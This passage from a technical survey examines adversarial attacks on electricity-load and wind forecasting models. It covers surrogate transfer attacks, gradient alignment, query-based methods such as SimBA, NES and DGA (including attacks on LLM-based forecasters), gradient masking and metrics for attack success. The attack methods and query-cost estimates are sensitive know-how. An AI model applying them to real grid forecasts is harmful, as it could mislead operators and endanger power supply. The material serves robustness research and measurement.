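Su and colleagues recorded transferred attacks that reduced a model's error, by up to 3.8% for a recurrent model on road traffic data. Their attack based on Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses no gradients, produced the same 3.8% fall whichever model they computed it on, including the target itself, so a wrong direction may not be the reason.

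The attacker can avoid the problem by deciding in advance whether to raise or lower the forecast. The surrogate then only needs to match the target's response to each input, as in the first table. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) uses this approach, as did the surrogate attack on the Swiss forecast.

### Alignment, gradient size and a stable surrogate

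Demontis and colleagues extend this reasoning to nonlinear models. They measure transfer by the target's loss on the altered input and approximate that loss with a straight line:

ℓ(x + δ̂) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ̂ᵀ∇ℓ

Here δ̂ is the perturbation computed on the surrogate and ∇ℓ is the target's input gradient. Suppose that the budget ε limits the total length of the perturbation (its L2 norm). The best perturbation for the surrogate then has length ε and points along the surrogate's own gradient, ∇ℓ̂. It increases the target's loss by

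Δℓ ≈ ε‖∇ℓ‖ cos θ ≤ ε‖∇ℓ‖

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The right-hand side is the increase from a white-box attack. The cosine, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment, is therefore the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. If the surrogate in the linear example has weights of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.2, the cosine is 0.88, so a transfer attack that raises the forecast achieves 88% of the white-box shift. Under the earlier budget, which limits each input separately, it achieves 80%.

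To test this, Demontis and colleagues trained several types of classifier to tell the digits 8 and 9 apart, each in a simple and a complex version, and attacked every model with perturbations computed on the others. When two models had better aligned gradients, their perturbations were more similar and transfer attacks between them came closer to the white-box result. The same pattern appeared in classifiers that detect Android malware. A defender who has both models can compute the alignment quickly, but a black-box attacker can only guess it without access to the target model.

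The formula also contains ‖∇ℓ‖, the size of the target's gradient, which limits every attack however good the surrogate is. Stronger regularisation, a penalty during training that keeps a model's weights small, reduced both the gradients and the damage from attacks. Gradient size indicates vulnerability only when comparing models of the same type. The complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients, but it wasn't the easiest to attack.

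The third factor is how much the surrogate's loss at a given input varies when the attacker retrains it on a fresh sample of the same data. A complex model's loss can have many small peaks that depend on the particular sample. An attack that climbs one of these peaks may have little effect on another model, even one of the same type. Simple surrogates have smoother losses, and attacks computed on them transferred better on average in the digit and malware experiments.

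This recommendation and Baronov and colleagues' advice to copy the target's architecture suit different attackers. Matching the architecture can improve alignment if the attacker knows it, but an attacker who doesn't will probably do better with a simple model than with a complicated one based on a guess.

Later work on image classifiers also links transfer to alignment and smoothness. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) fitted a regression to its attack results and found that gradient similarity and curvature were highly significant predictors of transfer. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) adjusted a surrogate to match other models more closely, which flattened the loss around its perturbations and made the attacks transfer better. If the loss has a broad peak, a slightly different model is also likely to have high loss at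 the same input.

Running more attack steps on the surrogate can make the attack transfer less well. In the targeted image attacks in *S4ST* (2024), the surrogate quickly became almost certain of the wrong class. Its gradients then shrank towards zero, and the perturbation fitted the surrogate more closely while becoming less aligned with other models. An attack that pushes a forecast towards a chosen curve could stall in a similar way. Once the surrogate's forecast matches the curve, the gradient is zero, even if the target model's forecast is still far from the curve.

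The white-box attack sets an upper limit on the damage a transfer attack can do only under the straight-line approximation. Demontis and colleagues note that a transfer attack sometimes does more damage than a white-box one, because a search on a smooth surrogate can avoid small peaks in the loss where a search on the target would get stuck.

### Does the theory apply to forecasts?

Demontis and colleagues tested only classifiers, but their derivation doesn't depend on classes. It requires a loss with a gradient, such as the squared error of a forecast. Two differences between classification and forecasting still matter.

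Their classifiers have the loss −y·f(x), where the label y is +1 or −1. The sign of the gradient depends partly on the label, which is the same for the surrogate and the target. With squared error, the sign depends instead on each model's forecast error, and the two errors can have opposite signs. When they do in the linear example, the alignment of the loss gradients is −0.88 instead of +0.88, even though the models respond to the inputs as similarly as before.

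The straight-line approximation is also less reliable when the model is accurate. For a linear forecaster with clean error e and a shift s in its forecast, the exact change in squared error is 2es + s². With e = 0.05 and s = −0.08, this is −0.0080 + 0.0064 = −0.0016. The approximation keeps only the first term, so it gives a squared error of 0.0025 − 0.0080 = −0.0055, which is impossible. An accurate model has a small e, so s² soon becomes the larger term as the shift grows, and it is positive whichever way the forecast moves. For accurate forecasters, the alignment of the forecast gradients is therefore a better guide to transfer than the alignment of the loss gradients.

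Other theoretical results concern classifiers and are harder to apply to forecasts. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves, under certain assumptions about the data, that two classifiers with almost no errors share some adversarial perturbations. *TRS* (2021) proves that if two accurate classifiers have similar decision boundaries on ordinary data, their boundaries are also similar on attacked data, as long as the attack doesn't change the distribution of the data too much. A forecaster has no decision boundary, and two forecast curves can stay close together while one is smooth and the other has small ripples, in which case their gradients will often disagree.

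Attacks don't always transfer between accurate classifiers either. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) constructs a task on which attacks don't transfer between a linear and a quadratic model. Transfer therefore depends on the data and the types of model, and theory can't establish whether attacks transfer between load or wind forecasting models without experiments.

### Why energy models might agree

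Accurate energy forecasting models have to reflect the same physical effects, which should help attacks transfer between them. Cold weather increases demand for heating, so any accurate winter demand model has to raise its forecast when the temperature falls. Similarly, any accurate wind power model has to forecast more output as the wind strengthens, until the turbines reach full power.

The linear Swiss model from the previous section shows how much an attacker might gain from this alone. If a surrogate had learned only that warm weather reduces winter load, the attacker would raise the temperature inputs for all three cities, lowering the target's forecast by 280 MW, or 64% of the 440 MW white-box shift. The attacker would get the rest only if the surrogate also reproduced the target's odd response to Lucerne, where warmth raises the forecast, and there is no physical reason to expect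 that.

The same reasoning suggests that transfer will vary from hour to hour. In mild weather, a change of one degree barely affects demand, so two good models may disagree about whether it raises or lowers demand. When the wind is strong enough for full output, an accurate wind model should hardly respond to small changes in wind speed. These are only predictions, but transfer varies similarly among images. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 digit images and tested them all on 100 target models. How well an example transferred depended far more on the original image than on the particular perturbation.

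Shared input data also seems to be important. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared attacks on the pixels of images with attacks on the values inside a classifier's layers. The pixel attacks transferred to other classifiers, but the internal attacks almost never did, although they worked on the model they were computed on. Pixels have the same meaning in every image model, whereas each model organises its internal values differently. Temperatures and meter readings are like pixels in this respect. If the surrogate and the target both use the temperature in Zurich, a false reading reaches both as the same input.

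However, training models on data from the same power grid doesn't guarantee that attacks will transfer well between them. Cheng, Yu and Follum, in *Enhancing Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Power System Event Classifiers via Transferability*, trained five networks to recognise grid disturbances from the same sensor data and found that attacks transferred only modestly between them, much less than is typical for images. They suggest that the sensor data's dimensions and distribution may be the reason. Their models were classifiers with architectures designed for images, so the result is only indirect evidence about forecasters.

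### How attackers try to improve transfer

Momentum, ensembles of surrogates and pooled gradients get their gradients from different sources, but all combine several gradients before changing the inputs. The parts that differ between gradients tend to cancel, while the parts they share add up.

Momentum combines gradients from successive steps of one attack:

m⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = μ·m⁽ᵏ⁾ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

Each step then follows the sign of m instead of the sign of the latest gradient. Dividing by ‖∇ₓL‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, gives every step the same influence. The factor μ sets how much of the previous m to keep, and Su and colleagues set it to 1, which keeps all of it.

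If the scaled gradient for one input is +0.3, −0.2, +0.3 and −0.2 over four steps, BIM moves the input up, down, up and down, back to where it started. With momentum at μ = 1, the running sum m is 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, so the input moves up every time. If the alternation comes from ripples in the surrogate's loss, momentum averages them out and keeps the underlying slope, which the target is more likely to share.

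If the gradient's signs stay the same throughout an attack, BIM takes the same steps with or without momentum. This may be why momentum did little to help BIM's attacks transfer between models in Su and colleagues' experiments. On the road traffic data, FGSM, BIM and BIM with momentum had identical results, as they would if the signs never changed.

An ensemble attack combines gradients from several surrogates. With the target weights of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1 from before, take three invented surrogates:

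| Model | Weights | Shift in the target's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate A | 0.7, −0.4, −0.2 | 0.08 |
| Surrogate B | 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Surrogate C | −0.1, −0.6, 0.2 | −0.02 |
| Average of the three | 0.37, −0.30, 0.10 | 0.10 |

Each of the three surrogates has one wrong sign, but their average has none, so it achieves the full white-box shift. Averaging works here because the wrong signs are on different inputs. If all three surrogates had the wrong sign for the first input, the average would too.

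Zhang and Sikdar used this principle in *Ensemble and Transfer Adversarial Attack on Smart Grid Demand-Response Mechanisms* to attack models that detect falsified demand data. They averaged the outputs of five networks, including a CNN and an LSTM, and took several gradient steps on the average. They then took one step on a single network, chosen at random to stand in for the unknown target, and repeated the cycle. The single-network step is meant to stop the perturbation from fitting the average too closely. The targets were classifiers, so the experiment supports the principle but doesn't measure its effect on forecasts.

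The effect of the number of surrogates is less clear. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) bounds the target's loss using the strength of the attack on the surrogates and the gap between the surrogates and the target. It therefore recommends using surrogates with different weaknesses and choosing perturbations in flat regions of the loss. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, however, the number of models used to compute a pixel attack seemed to make no difference. Both results can be true if the added models resembled the existing ones. Load forecasting models trained on the same public data could be similar in this way, since they may all learn the same accidental patterns.

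Su and colleagues' method needs only one surrogate and combines gradients from overlapping input windows. With a window of 96 hourly readings, each reading appears in up to 96 successive inputs, in a different position each time. The attack adds up the reading's gradients from all these windows and uses the total, with momentum, to choose a single change:

gₜ = Σᵢ ∂L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)/∂vₜ

where vₜ is the reading at time t and the sum runs over every window xᵢ that contains it. This guarantees the consistency over time that a single recorded value requires. It should also help transfer, because the overlapping windows act as slightly shifted copies of the same data. A gradient that depends on a reading being in, say, the 40th position will mostly cancel. The computing cost is about the same as for PGD, since each step still needs only one gradient calculation per window.

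Su and colleagues plotted the perturbations from four surrogates for one sample of the traffic data. The perturbations looked much alike with pooled gradients but differed widely with momentum alone. One sample is weak evidence, but another of their tests also suggests that pooling removes directions that work on only one model. In that test, the rival methods computed a separate perturbation for every window, and the surrogate was TimesNet, a convolutional forecaster. FGSM raised TimesNet's squared error by 86%, compared with 15% for the pooled method. On three other models, however, the pooledattack raised the error by 0.87% on average, and FGSM by 0.17%.

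A live attacker could not carry out this attack as Su and colleagues tested it. When a meter reading arrives, only one of the windows that will eventually contain it is complete. The others include readings from up to 95 hours later, and the loss also requires future values. The attacker would have to forecast all of these values, and any forecast errors would carry over into the pooled gradient.

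## What can an attacker achieve by querying a forecasting service?

An attacker who can send inputs to the target model and read its forecasts doesn't need a surrogate. They can change an input, measure how far the forecast moves and use these measurements to build a perturbation. This avoids the main uncertainty of a transfer attack because the attacker observes the target's own response, but attacking each forecast can take many queries.

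*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) notes that attacks on classifiers are generally stronger when the classifier returns a score for each class instead of only the predicted class. A forecasting service always returns numbers, so the attacker can see even a small effect from changing the input. An hourly day-ahead forecast gives the attacker 24 numbers per query.

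### Estimating a gradient from forecasts

The attacker can estimate each value of the input gradient with two queries, one with that input slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered:

ĝᵢ = [F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here F is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, h is the size of the step, and eᵢ means that only input i changes. In the linear Swiss example, raising the Zurich temperature by half a degree lowers the forecast from 8,600 to 8,570 MW, and lowering the temperature by half a degree raises the forecast to 8,630 MW. The estimate is (8,570 − 8,630) / 1 = −60 MW per degree, which equals the model's weight for Zurich.

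A full gradient for d inputs takes 2d queries. With 24 hourly temperatures in five cities, d is 120, so each step of the attack takes 240 queries and ten steps take 2,400. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* gives the price of TimeGPT's standard plan as $99 a month for 10,000 calls, so ten steps would cost about $24 per forecast. (Chen and colleagues also ran a query attack on the Swiss load forecast, which a later section covers along with its effects on the grid.)

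Attacks on image models need many more queries. *ZOO* (2017) introduced an attack named after zeroth-order optimisation, which uses only a function's values. The paper calculates that estimating one full gradient for a large image classifier would take 536,406 queries, so the attack updates one input value or a small batch of values at a time. On images, it worked about as well as the white-box attack it was based on, and much better than transfer from a substitute model.

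The gradient estimates can be rough, since FGSM uses only the sign of each value. But the attacker has to change each input enough to affect the forecast the service returns. Changing the Zurich temperature by 0.001 degrees, for example, shifts the forecast by 0.06 MW, which the attacker usually won't see if the service rounds to whole megawatts.

An attacker who tries to push the forecast away from the model's own clean forecast starts at a zero gradient, and estimating the gradient from queries doesn't avoid this. At the clean input, raising or lowering a temperature by h moves a linear forecast equally far from the clean one, so the two-sided difference is zero. The attacker again needs a random start or a chosen direction.

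### Random directions and evolution strategies

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced SimBA, which skips the gradient estimate. It picks a direction at random from a set of perpendicular directions, such as "change only the 14:00 reading", and takes a step. If the step helps, the attacker keeps it. If not, they try the opposite step. If neither helps, they leave the input unchanged. Each direction takes one or two queries.

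Evolution strategies change all the inputs at once. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) used a version called natural evolution strategies (NES), which maximises the average of F over random points around x instead of F at x itself. With n random vectors uⱼ and a spread of σ, the two-sided estimate is

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) Σⱼ [F(x + σuⱼ) − F(x − σuⱼ)] uⱼ

Each pair of queries shows how much one random pattern of input changes raises or lowers F. Adding up the patterns, weighted by their effects, gives a noisy estimate of how each input affects F.

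We can calculate the savings for a linear model with 120 inputs and weights of equal magnitude. The attacker wants to raise the forecast, has 40 queries, and can change each input by at most ε.

| Method | What 40 queries provide | Share of the white-box shift |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided differences | The correct sign for 20 inputs | 17% |
| SimBA with steps of ε | The correct change to about 26 inputs | 22% |
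| NES, then a step by sign | A guess for all 120 inputs, about 66% of them correct | 32% |

NES performs best here because combining many rough estimates is more useful than having a few precise ones. If only a few inputs mattered and the attacker knew which, testing them directly would work better. Zhang and colleagues found that forecasts were most sensitive to the most recent readings, so an attacker could use fewer queries by starting with those.

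### Six foundation models under attack

Zhang and colleagues compared gradient and query attacks on six pretrained foundation models: TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS. They used eight public datasets, including the electricity use of 370 customers and the output of 137 solar plants. In the main comparison, each model received 128 past values and forecast the next 48 for electricity and solar.

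PGD ran for 300 steps, and ZOO was limited to 500 queries. SimBA had no fixed limit, because its number of steps depended on the budget and the set of directions. The score is the increase in error divided by the clean error, so a score of 1 (100% degradation) means the attack doubled the error. The table shows averages over 16 budgets.

| Model | Electricity, PGD | Electricity, SimBA | Solar, PGD | Solar, SimBA |
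|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 27.25 | 1.45 | 48.79 | 3.03 |
| Moirai | 0.31 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.72 |
| UniTS | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| TimeMoE | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| Chronos | Not tested | 0.05 | Not tested | 0.63 |
| TabPFN-TS | Not tested | 0.53 | Not tested | 1.64 |

On the electricity data, PGD increased TimesFM's error by 2,725% and SimBA increased it by 145%. TimesFM's clean error was 27% of average load, so PGD raised it to more than seven times the average load. An error that large would probably make the attack easy to notice, and a control room would be unlikely to act on the forecast.

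The gap between PGD and SimBA on TimesFM was much smaller in targeted attacks. When the target was half the clean forecast, PGD closed 70% of the distance to it and SimBA closed 61%, averaged over datasets and budgets. An attacker who wants a believable forecast that is too low may therefore do nearly as well with only query access. Chronos was much harder to steer, and SimBA moved its forecasts away from this target.

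SimBA also had trouble changing only part of a forecast. When the target shifted just the first or last quarter of the forecast period, the attack moved every model's forecast further from the target on average. Query access was therefore more useful for scaling a whole forecast than for creating a false evening peak.

ZOO was the weakest of the three attacks, probably because of its query limit. Estimating a full gradient over all 128 inputs takes 256 queries, so 500 queries allow about two steps. PGD had 300 steps with exact gradients, and estimating that many gradients would take 76,800 queries. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well ZOO would work with a larger query budget.

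### When a gradient attack understates the weakness

TimeMoE was the only model on which SimBA did more damage than PGD on both electricity and solar data, and SimBA also did more damage to it on the other six datasets. An attacker with the model's parameters can also run SimBA, so the best white-box result on electricity is at least SimBA's 0.37, and PGD's 0.19 understates the model's weakness.

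The likely cause is gradient masking, where a model's gradients are of little use to an attacker who could still manipulate its output. Suppose a load model rounds each temperature to the nearest degree. Its forecast doesn't respond to tiny temperature changes, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. Raising the Zurich temperature by a full degree still lowers the forecast by 60 MW, and SimBA can find this if its steps are large enough. Finite differences with a tiny h would also miss it.

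TimeMoE is a mixture of experts, in which a gate sends data to a few of many specialised subnetworks. It doesn't round its inputs, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gate disrupts the gradients. A gradient describes the effect of small input changes while the choice of subnetworks stays the same, so it can miss the effect of switching to others. SimBA instead queries the model with the changed input, so the forecast it measures includes the effect of any switch.

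The zero gradient at the clean input can't fully explain the reversal, because the reversal also appeared in targeted attacks, where the gradient doesn't usually start at zero. When the target was half the clean forecast, PGD moved TimeMoE's forecasts slightly away from the target, while SimBA closed 60% of the distance.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists better results from black-box than from white-box attacks as a warning sign of gradient masking. The researchers examined nine defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing or wrong, varied at random, or had become too small or too large to use. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. One of their methods runs the model normally but, when computing the gradient, replaces the part that blocks it with a smooth approximation.

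Zhang and colleagues tested Chronos and TabPFN-TS only with query-based attacks. Both models sort values into a fixed set of bins, which makes standard gradient attacks impractical. A white-box attacker might still get useful gradients by replacing the bins with a smooth function, so Chronos's fairly low SimBA scores don't establish that it would resist such an attacker.

A model can also have masked gradients without showing the usual signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that five common signs together are not a conclusive test. UniTS had low scores under both PGD and SimBA, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its training on several tasks at once. They may be right, but the scores would also be low if both attacks were weak.

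### How far a small query budget goes

An attacker can save queries by searching only patterns that are likely to affect the forecast. *TSFAdv*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, looks for these patterns in the frequencies of the input. Any window of readings can be written as a sum of waves, such as a daily cycle and a weekly one. Changing a wave's magnitude makes its swings larger or smaller, and changing its phase moves its peaks earlier or later. TSFAdv measures how sensitive a model is to both kinds of change and uses the results to guide NES.

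If ten waves account for most of a model's response, for example, the attacker has to test 20 values, a magnitude and a phase for each wave, instead of 128 readings. A two-sided gradient then takes 40 queries instead of 256. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, SimBA did worse with low-frequency waves than with single readings, and best with wavelets, which are short patterns of different lengths. Smooth waves aren't always better, which may be why TSFAdv's sensitivity measurements are useful.

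With 200 queries and seven types of forecasting model, TSFAdv had median improvements of 38.78% in dynamic time warping and 26.47% in slope error. Dynamic time warping compares the shapes of two curves while allowing for shifts in time, and slope error measures whether the curves rise and fall together. These figures appear to be gains over other query attacks, so they aren't comparable with increases over a model's error on unaltered data.

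Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, use far fewer queries. Their targets include TimeGPT and LLMTime, which writes the readings out as text and has a language model such as GPT-4 continue the sequence. Their method, directional gradient approximation (DGA), compares the forecast for the clean input with the forecast for the same input plus a small random signal θ:

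g = [L(x + θ) − L(x)] / θ

L is the distance between the forecast and a target series of random noise. The attack moves every reading up or down by ε, depending on the sign of g.

The formula needs only two queries, but it gives the attacker very little information. The numerator is a single number, so the signs of g either match those of the random vector θ or are all reversed, and the attacker can only choose between these two patterns. As printed, the formula gives the pattern that moves the forecast away from the target, so a minus sign may be missing. For a linear model with 96 inputs of equal weight, choosing the better pattern would achieve about 8% of the white-box shift on average.

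The results on ETTh1, a dataset from electricity transformers, were correspondingly modest. With changes of 2% of the mean, DGA raised the MAE of LLMTime with GPT-4 by 15%, from 0.202 to 0.232, while random noise of the same size raised it by 5%. TimeGPT's MAE rose by only 3%.

*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* reports larger effects from DGA at a perturbation scale of 0.2. The table shows how much the MAE worsened. Time-LLM is a forecaster built around a pretrained language model.

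| Data | TimeGPT | TimesFM | Time-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load in northern Illinois | 59% | 65% | 16% |
| Electricity consumption in Romania | 175% | 91% | 33% |
| Transformer oil temperature | 28% | 32% | 43% |

On the Illinois load, the same study also ran gradient attacks on TimesFM at the same scale. FGSM raised the MAE by 108%, BIM by 153% and PGD by 159%. DGA's 65% was about two-fifths of the PGD increase, much more than two queries should achieve on a linear model. However, the white-box attacks were set up to push the forecast toward zero instead of maximizing the error, which may have made them less damaging. The researchers also made sure that their attacks succeeded before testing a detector on them, and it isn't clear whether they discarded failures. Without a random-noise baseline, it's hard to tell how much of the damage came from DGA's choice of direction.

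A larger query budget can make very sparse attacks possible. *Learn from Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested nVITA, which uses differential evolution to combine and improve a population of candidate attacks. nVITA could change one value per input window and used 15 candidates for up to 60 rounds, or around 900 queries if it tests every candidate once per round. On German electricity consumption, at the larger of two budgets, it raised a CNN's relative error from 0.591 to 0.917, where 1 is no better than always forecasting the average. FGSM raised the error to 1.298 by changing every value.

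Xiao and colleagues then trained a small network on 100 nVITA attacks to imitate the method. The network needed no further queries, but it raised the CNN's error only to 0.705. Producing the 100 training examples could take about 90,000 queries, so the approach saves queries only if the attacker alters many more forecasts afterwards.

### Querying a live forecaster

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker can change any reading in the input window, but on a live data feed, the model has already used the older readings. The perturbations must also agree across successive windows, as Su and colleagues require.

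*On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters* (Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil) describes an attack in which the attacker can change only the newest reading, by a fixed amount. At each time step, the attacker makes their own forecast of the next value, then queries the model three times, with the reading unchanged, raised and lowered. They choose the version they expect to cause the most harm.

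The targeted models forecast mobile network capacity from the last six readings. The attack, with changes equal to 10% of peak traffic, raised the loss from 0.13 to 0.31 when the attacker's own forecasts were accurate, and raised it less when they weren't. An energy model with a window of 96 or more readings would probably respond less to a single changed reading, but the changes would build up as the window moved forward.

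### Query attacks and transfer attacks compared

Querying a model doesn't let an attacker alter an operator's data. An attacker with a TimeGPT account can test false readings on the same model that a utility using the service relies on, but the attack works only if those readings also get into the utility's own requests. If the utility runs its model in-house, an outsider normally can't query it.

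| Requirement | Query attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the target's outputs | Forecasts for inputs the attacker chooses | None |
| Data | The input window to be altered | Past data similar to the target's training data, plus the input window |
| Main cost | From two to thousands of queries per forecast | Training a surrogate, then little per forecast |
| Traces before the attack | Many similar requests in the service's logs | None in the target's logs |

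A query attacker can work without the training data but needs the current input, because the perturbation is fitted to it. That input could be hard to get if it consists of a utility's private meter readings. The attacker also has to finish querying before the operator runs the forecast, whereas a transfer attacker can train the surrogate weeks earlier and compute the perturbation in seconds.

Finite-difference requests are easy to spot in the logs because all 240 are identical except for one value each. NES requests differ in every value but cluster around one input. If the attacker uses their own account, these requests appear in the provider's logs and not in the utility's, so the provider is better placed to notice them or limit queries.

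An attacker can also combine the two methods by using a surrogate to choose which directions to test on the target. *PriSM* (Ntais and Avgerinos, 2026) found that information from a surrogate reduced the number of queries by 30 to 60% on three image datasets. The same reduction for the 120 temperatures would lower the number of queries per gradient step from 240 to between 96 and 168.

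## How should a transfer attack on a forecast be measured?

Unlike a query attacker, a transfer attacker doesn't see how far each change moves the target's forecast, so only someone who has both the surrogate and the target can measure how well the attack works. Researchers do this in experiments, and the gap they find between white-box and transfer attacks depends partly on the measure they use.

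### The surrogate-by-target matrix

In the usual experiment, researchers train several models for the same forecasting task, compute perturbations on each model and test them on all the models. Su and colleagues do this with four models. The results form a matrix with a row for each surrogate and a column for each target. The diagonal cells hold white-box results, because the surrogate and the target are the same model, and the other cells hold transfer results.

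This example uses invented MAPEs for three models, with two extra rows for comparison:

| Source of the perturbation | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | 2.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Random noise | 2.4% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Model A | **10.0%** | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| Model B | 6.0% | **5.5%** | 4.4% |
| Model C | 3.0% | 3.1% | **5.0%** |

Each column compares attackers against one target, and each row shows how well attacks built on one surrogate work against several targets. In the example below, B is the surrogate and A is the target. A's MAPE is 2% on clean data, 10% under the white-box attack, 6% under the transfer attack and 2.4% under random noise.

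An average of transfer results should leave out the diagonal, where an attack is tested on the model it was computed on, but published averages sometimes include it. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks computed on one image classifier against that classifier and 12 other models and defences. FGSM succeeded 30.3% of the time on average and BIM 27.7%. These averages include the original classifier, which BIM fooled 99.6% of the time and FGSM 49.2%. Without it, FGSM averages 28.7% and BIM 21.7%, so FGSM's lead grows from 2.6 percentage points to 7.

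### Degradation and relative error deviation

The formula for degradation is:

Degradation = 100 × (E_attack − E_clean) / E_clean

In the worked example, it is 400% for the white-box attack, 200% for the transfer attack and 20% for noise.

Dividing the increase in error by the clean error makes attacks on very accurate models look more powerful. If an attack adds 4 percentage points to the errors of two models with clean errors of 1% and 4%, the degradation is 400% for the first and 100% for the second. But an operator would still prefer the first model, because its error under attack is 5%, compared with 8% for the second.

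The wind power results of Heinrich and colleagues include a case like this. Under untargeted PGD, the error of the adversarially trained CNN rose from 6.22% to 7.77% of capacity, a degradation of 25%. The ordinary LSTM's error rose from 12.90% to 15.30%, a degradation of only 19%. Yet the CNN had a much smaller error under attack than the LSTM had on clean data. (The CNN had the easier task, since variations at individual wind farms partly cancel out across Germany.)

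Degradation also depends on the error measure. An attack that doubles the RMSE quadruples the MSE, so its degradation is 100% in RMSE and 300% in MSE. A reader can't compare the two figures without converting one to the other's measure.

The relative error deviation (RED), which Zhang and colleagues introduced for their tests of foundation models, has a separate formula for each kind of attack:

RED = (E_attack − E_clean) / E_clean for an untargeted attack

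RED = (E_clean − E_attack) / E_clean for a targeted attack

In the first formula, E is the forecast error, so RED is degradation written as a fraction instead of a percentage. In the second, E is the distance between the forecast and the attacker's target curve, so RED is the share of that distance that the attack closes. Targeted RED can't exceed 1, while untargeted RED has no upper limit. A score of 0.7 is therefore a near success for a targeted attack but may be modest for an untargeted one.

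Zhang and colleagues warn that RED can overstate an attack's effect when the clean error is very low. They therefore also plot robustness curves, which show the absolute error at each perturbation budget. An operator can use such a curve, but not an average over 16 budgets, to find the budget at which a forecast becomes unusable.

### Robustness scores and success rates

The Total Adversarial Robustness Score (TARS) of Heinrich and colleagues combines the damage to the forecast with the attacker's success in reaching a target. The first part is the performance robustness score:

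PRS = min(exp(1 − E_attack / E_clean), 1)

It is 1 if the attack doesn't increase the error, 0.37 if the error doubles and 0.14 if it triples, as in the worked example. The second part is the deformation robustness score:

DRS = min(exp(1 − d_clean / d_attack), 1)

Here d_clean is the distance between the clean forecast and the attacker's target curve, and d_attack is the distance that remains after the attack. Halving the distance gives a DRS of 0.37. The two parts combine as follows:

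TARS = (1 + β²) × PRS × DRS / (β² × PRS + DRS)

With β = 1, TARS is the harmonic mean of the PRS and the DRS, so a PRS of 0.14 and a DRS of 0.37 give a TARS of 0.20. A larger β gives more weight to the DRS. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score, so a model needs to do well on both to count as robust.

The exponential compresses differences between strong attacks. An attack that multiplies the error by 5 gives a PRS of 0.02, and one that multiplies it by 50 gives a PRS of practically zero. Heinrich and colleagues calculate a score for each forecast and then average the scores, so the cap at 1 prevents forecasts that improve from offsetting those that get worse. If an attack raises the error of half the forecasts by 10% and lowers the error of the other half by 10%, the first half scores 0.90 and the second half 1. The average PRS is then 0.95, even though the average error hasn't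 changed. Their CNN had a PRS of 0.93 under random noise, although its average RMSE fell slightly from 5.24% to 5.22%. The cap matters particularly for transfer attacks, because they sometimes reduce the target's error.

PRS and degradation can rank models differently. The adversarially trained CNN was more robust than the ordinary LSTM by PRS (0.82 against 0.79) but less robust by degradation (25% against 19%).

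A simpler measure is the threshold success rate, the share of forecasts whose error under attack exceeds a limit that matters to the operator, such as 5%. But some forecasts may exceed the limit without an attack, and those shouldn't count as successes. Wang and colleagues, for example, count every misclassified image as a success. The success rates of FGSM, BIM and BIM with momentum ranged from 37 to 58% against an ordinary network, but all were about 40% against an adversarially trained one, which probably misclassified many of the images without any attack.

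Su and colleagues' definition of an adversarial perturbation avoids this by using two limits. The clean error must be at most ξ, an acceptable level, and the attacked error must be above γ, an unacceptable one. A researcher could set ξ at 3% and γ at 5%, for example, and calculate the success rate only over forecasts with a clean error of at most 3%.

A success rate doesn't show how large the errors are, and very different sets of errors can have the same average. If the average MAPE is 6%, every forecast could be wrong by 6%, which is a success rate of 100% when any error above 5% counts as a success. Alternatively, four-fifths of forecasts could be wrong by 2% and the rest by 22%, which is a success rate of 20%. The operator's costs could be very different in the two cases, and they also depend on the direction and timing of the errors.

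### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio is the error added by a transfer attack divided by the error added by a white-box attack on the same target at the same budget:

Transfer ratio = (E_transfer − E_clean) / (E_white-box − E_clean)

In the worked example, the ratio is (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.50, so an attacker without the target model does half as much damage as one who has it.

Part of this damage would occur even if the inputs were changed at random. Subtracting the error under noise instead of the clean error gives (6 − 2.4) / (10 − 2.4), or about 0.47. The correction is small here because noise has little effect on the model. If noise had raised the MAPE to 4%, the corrected ratio would be 0.33.

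The target has to be the same in both parts of the ratio. Computing one perturbation on the surrogate and comparing the damage it does to each model mixes transferability with differences in the models' vulnerability. In the matrix, B's perturbation adds 4 percentage points to A's error and 3 to B's own, which gives a ratio of 1.33. The ratio is above 1 because A is more vulnerable, not because the attack gets stronger when it transfers.

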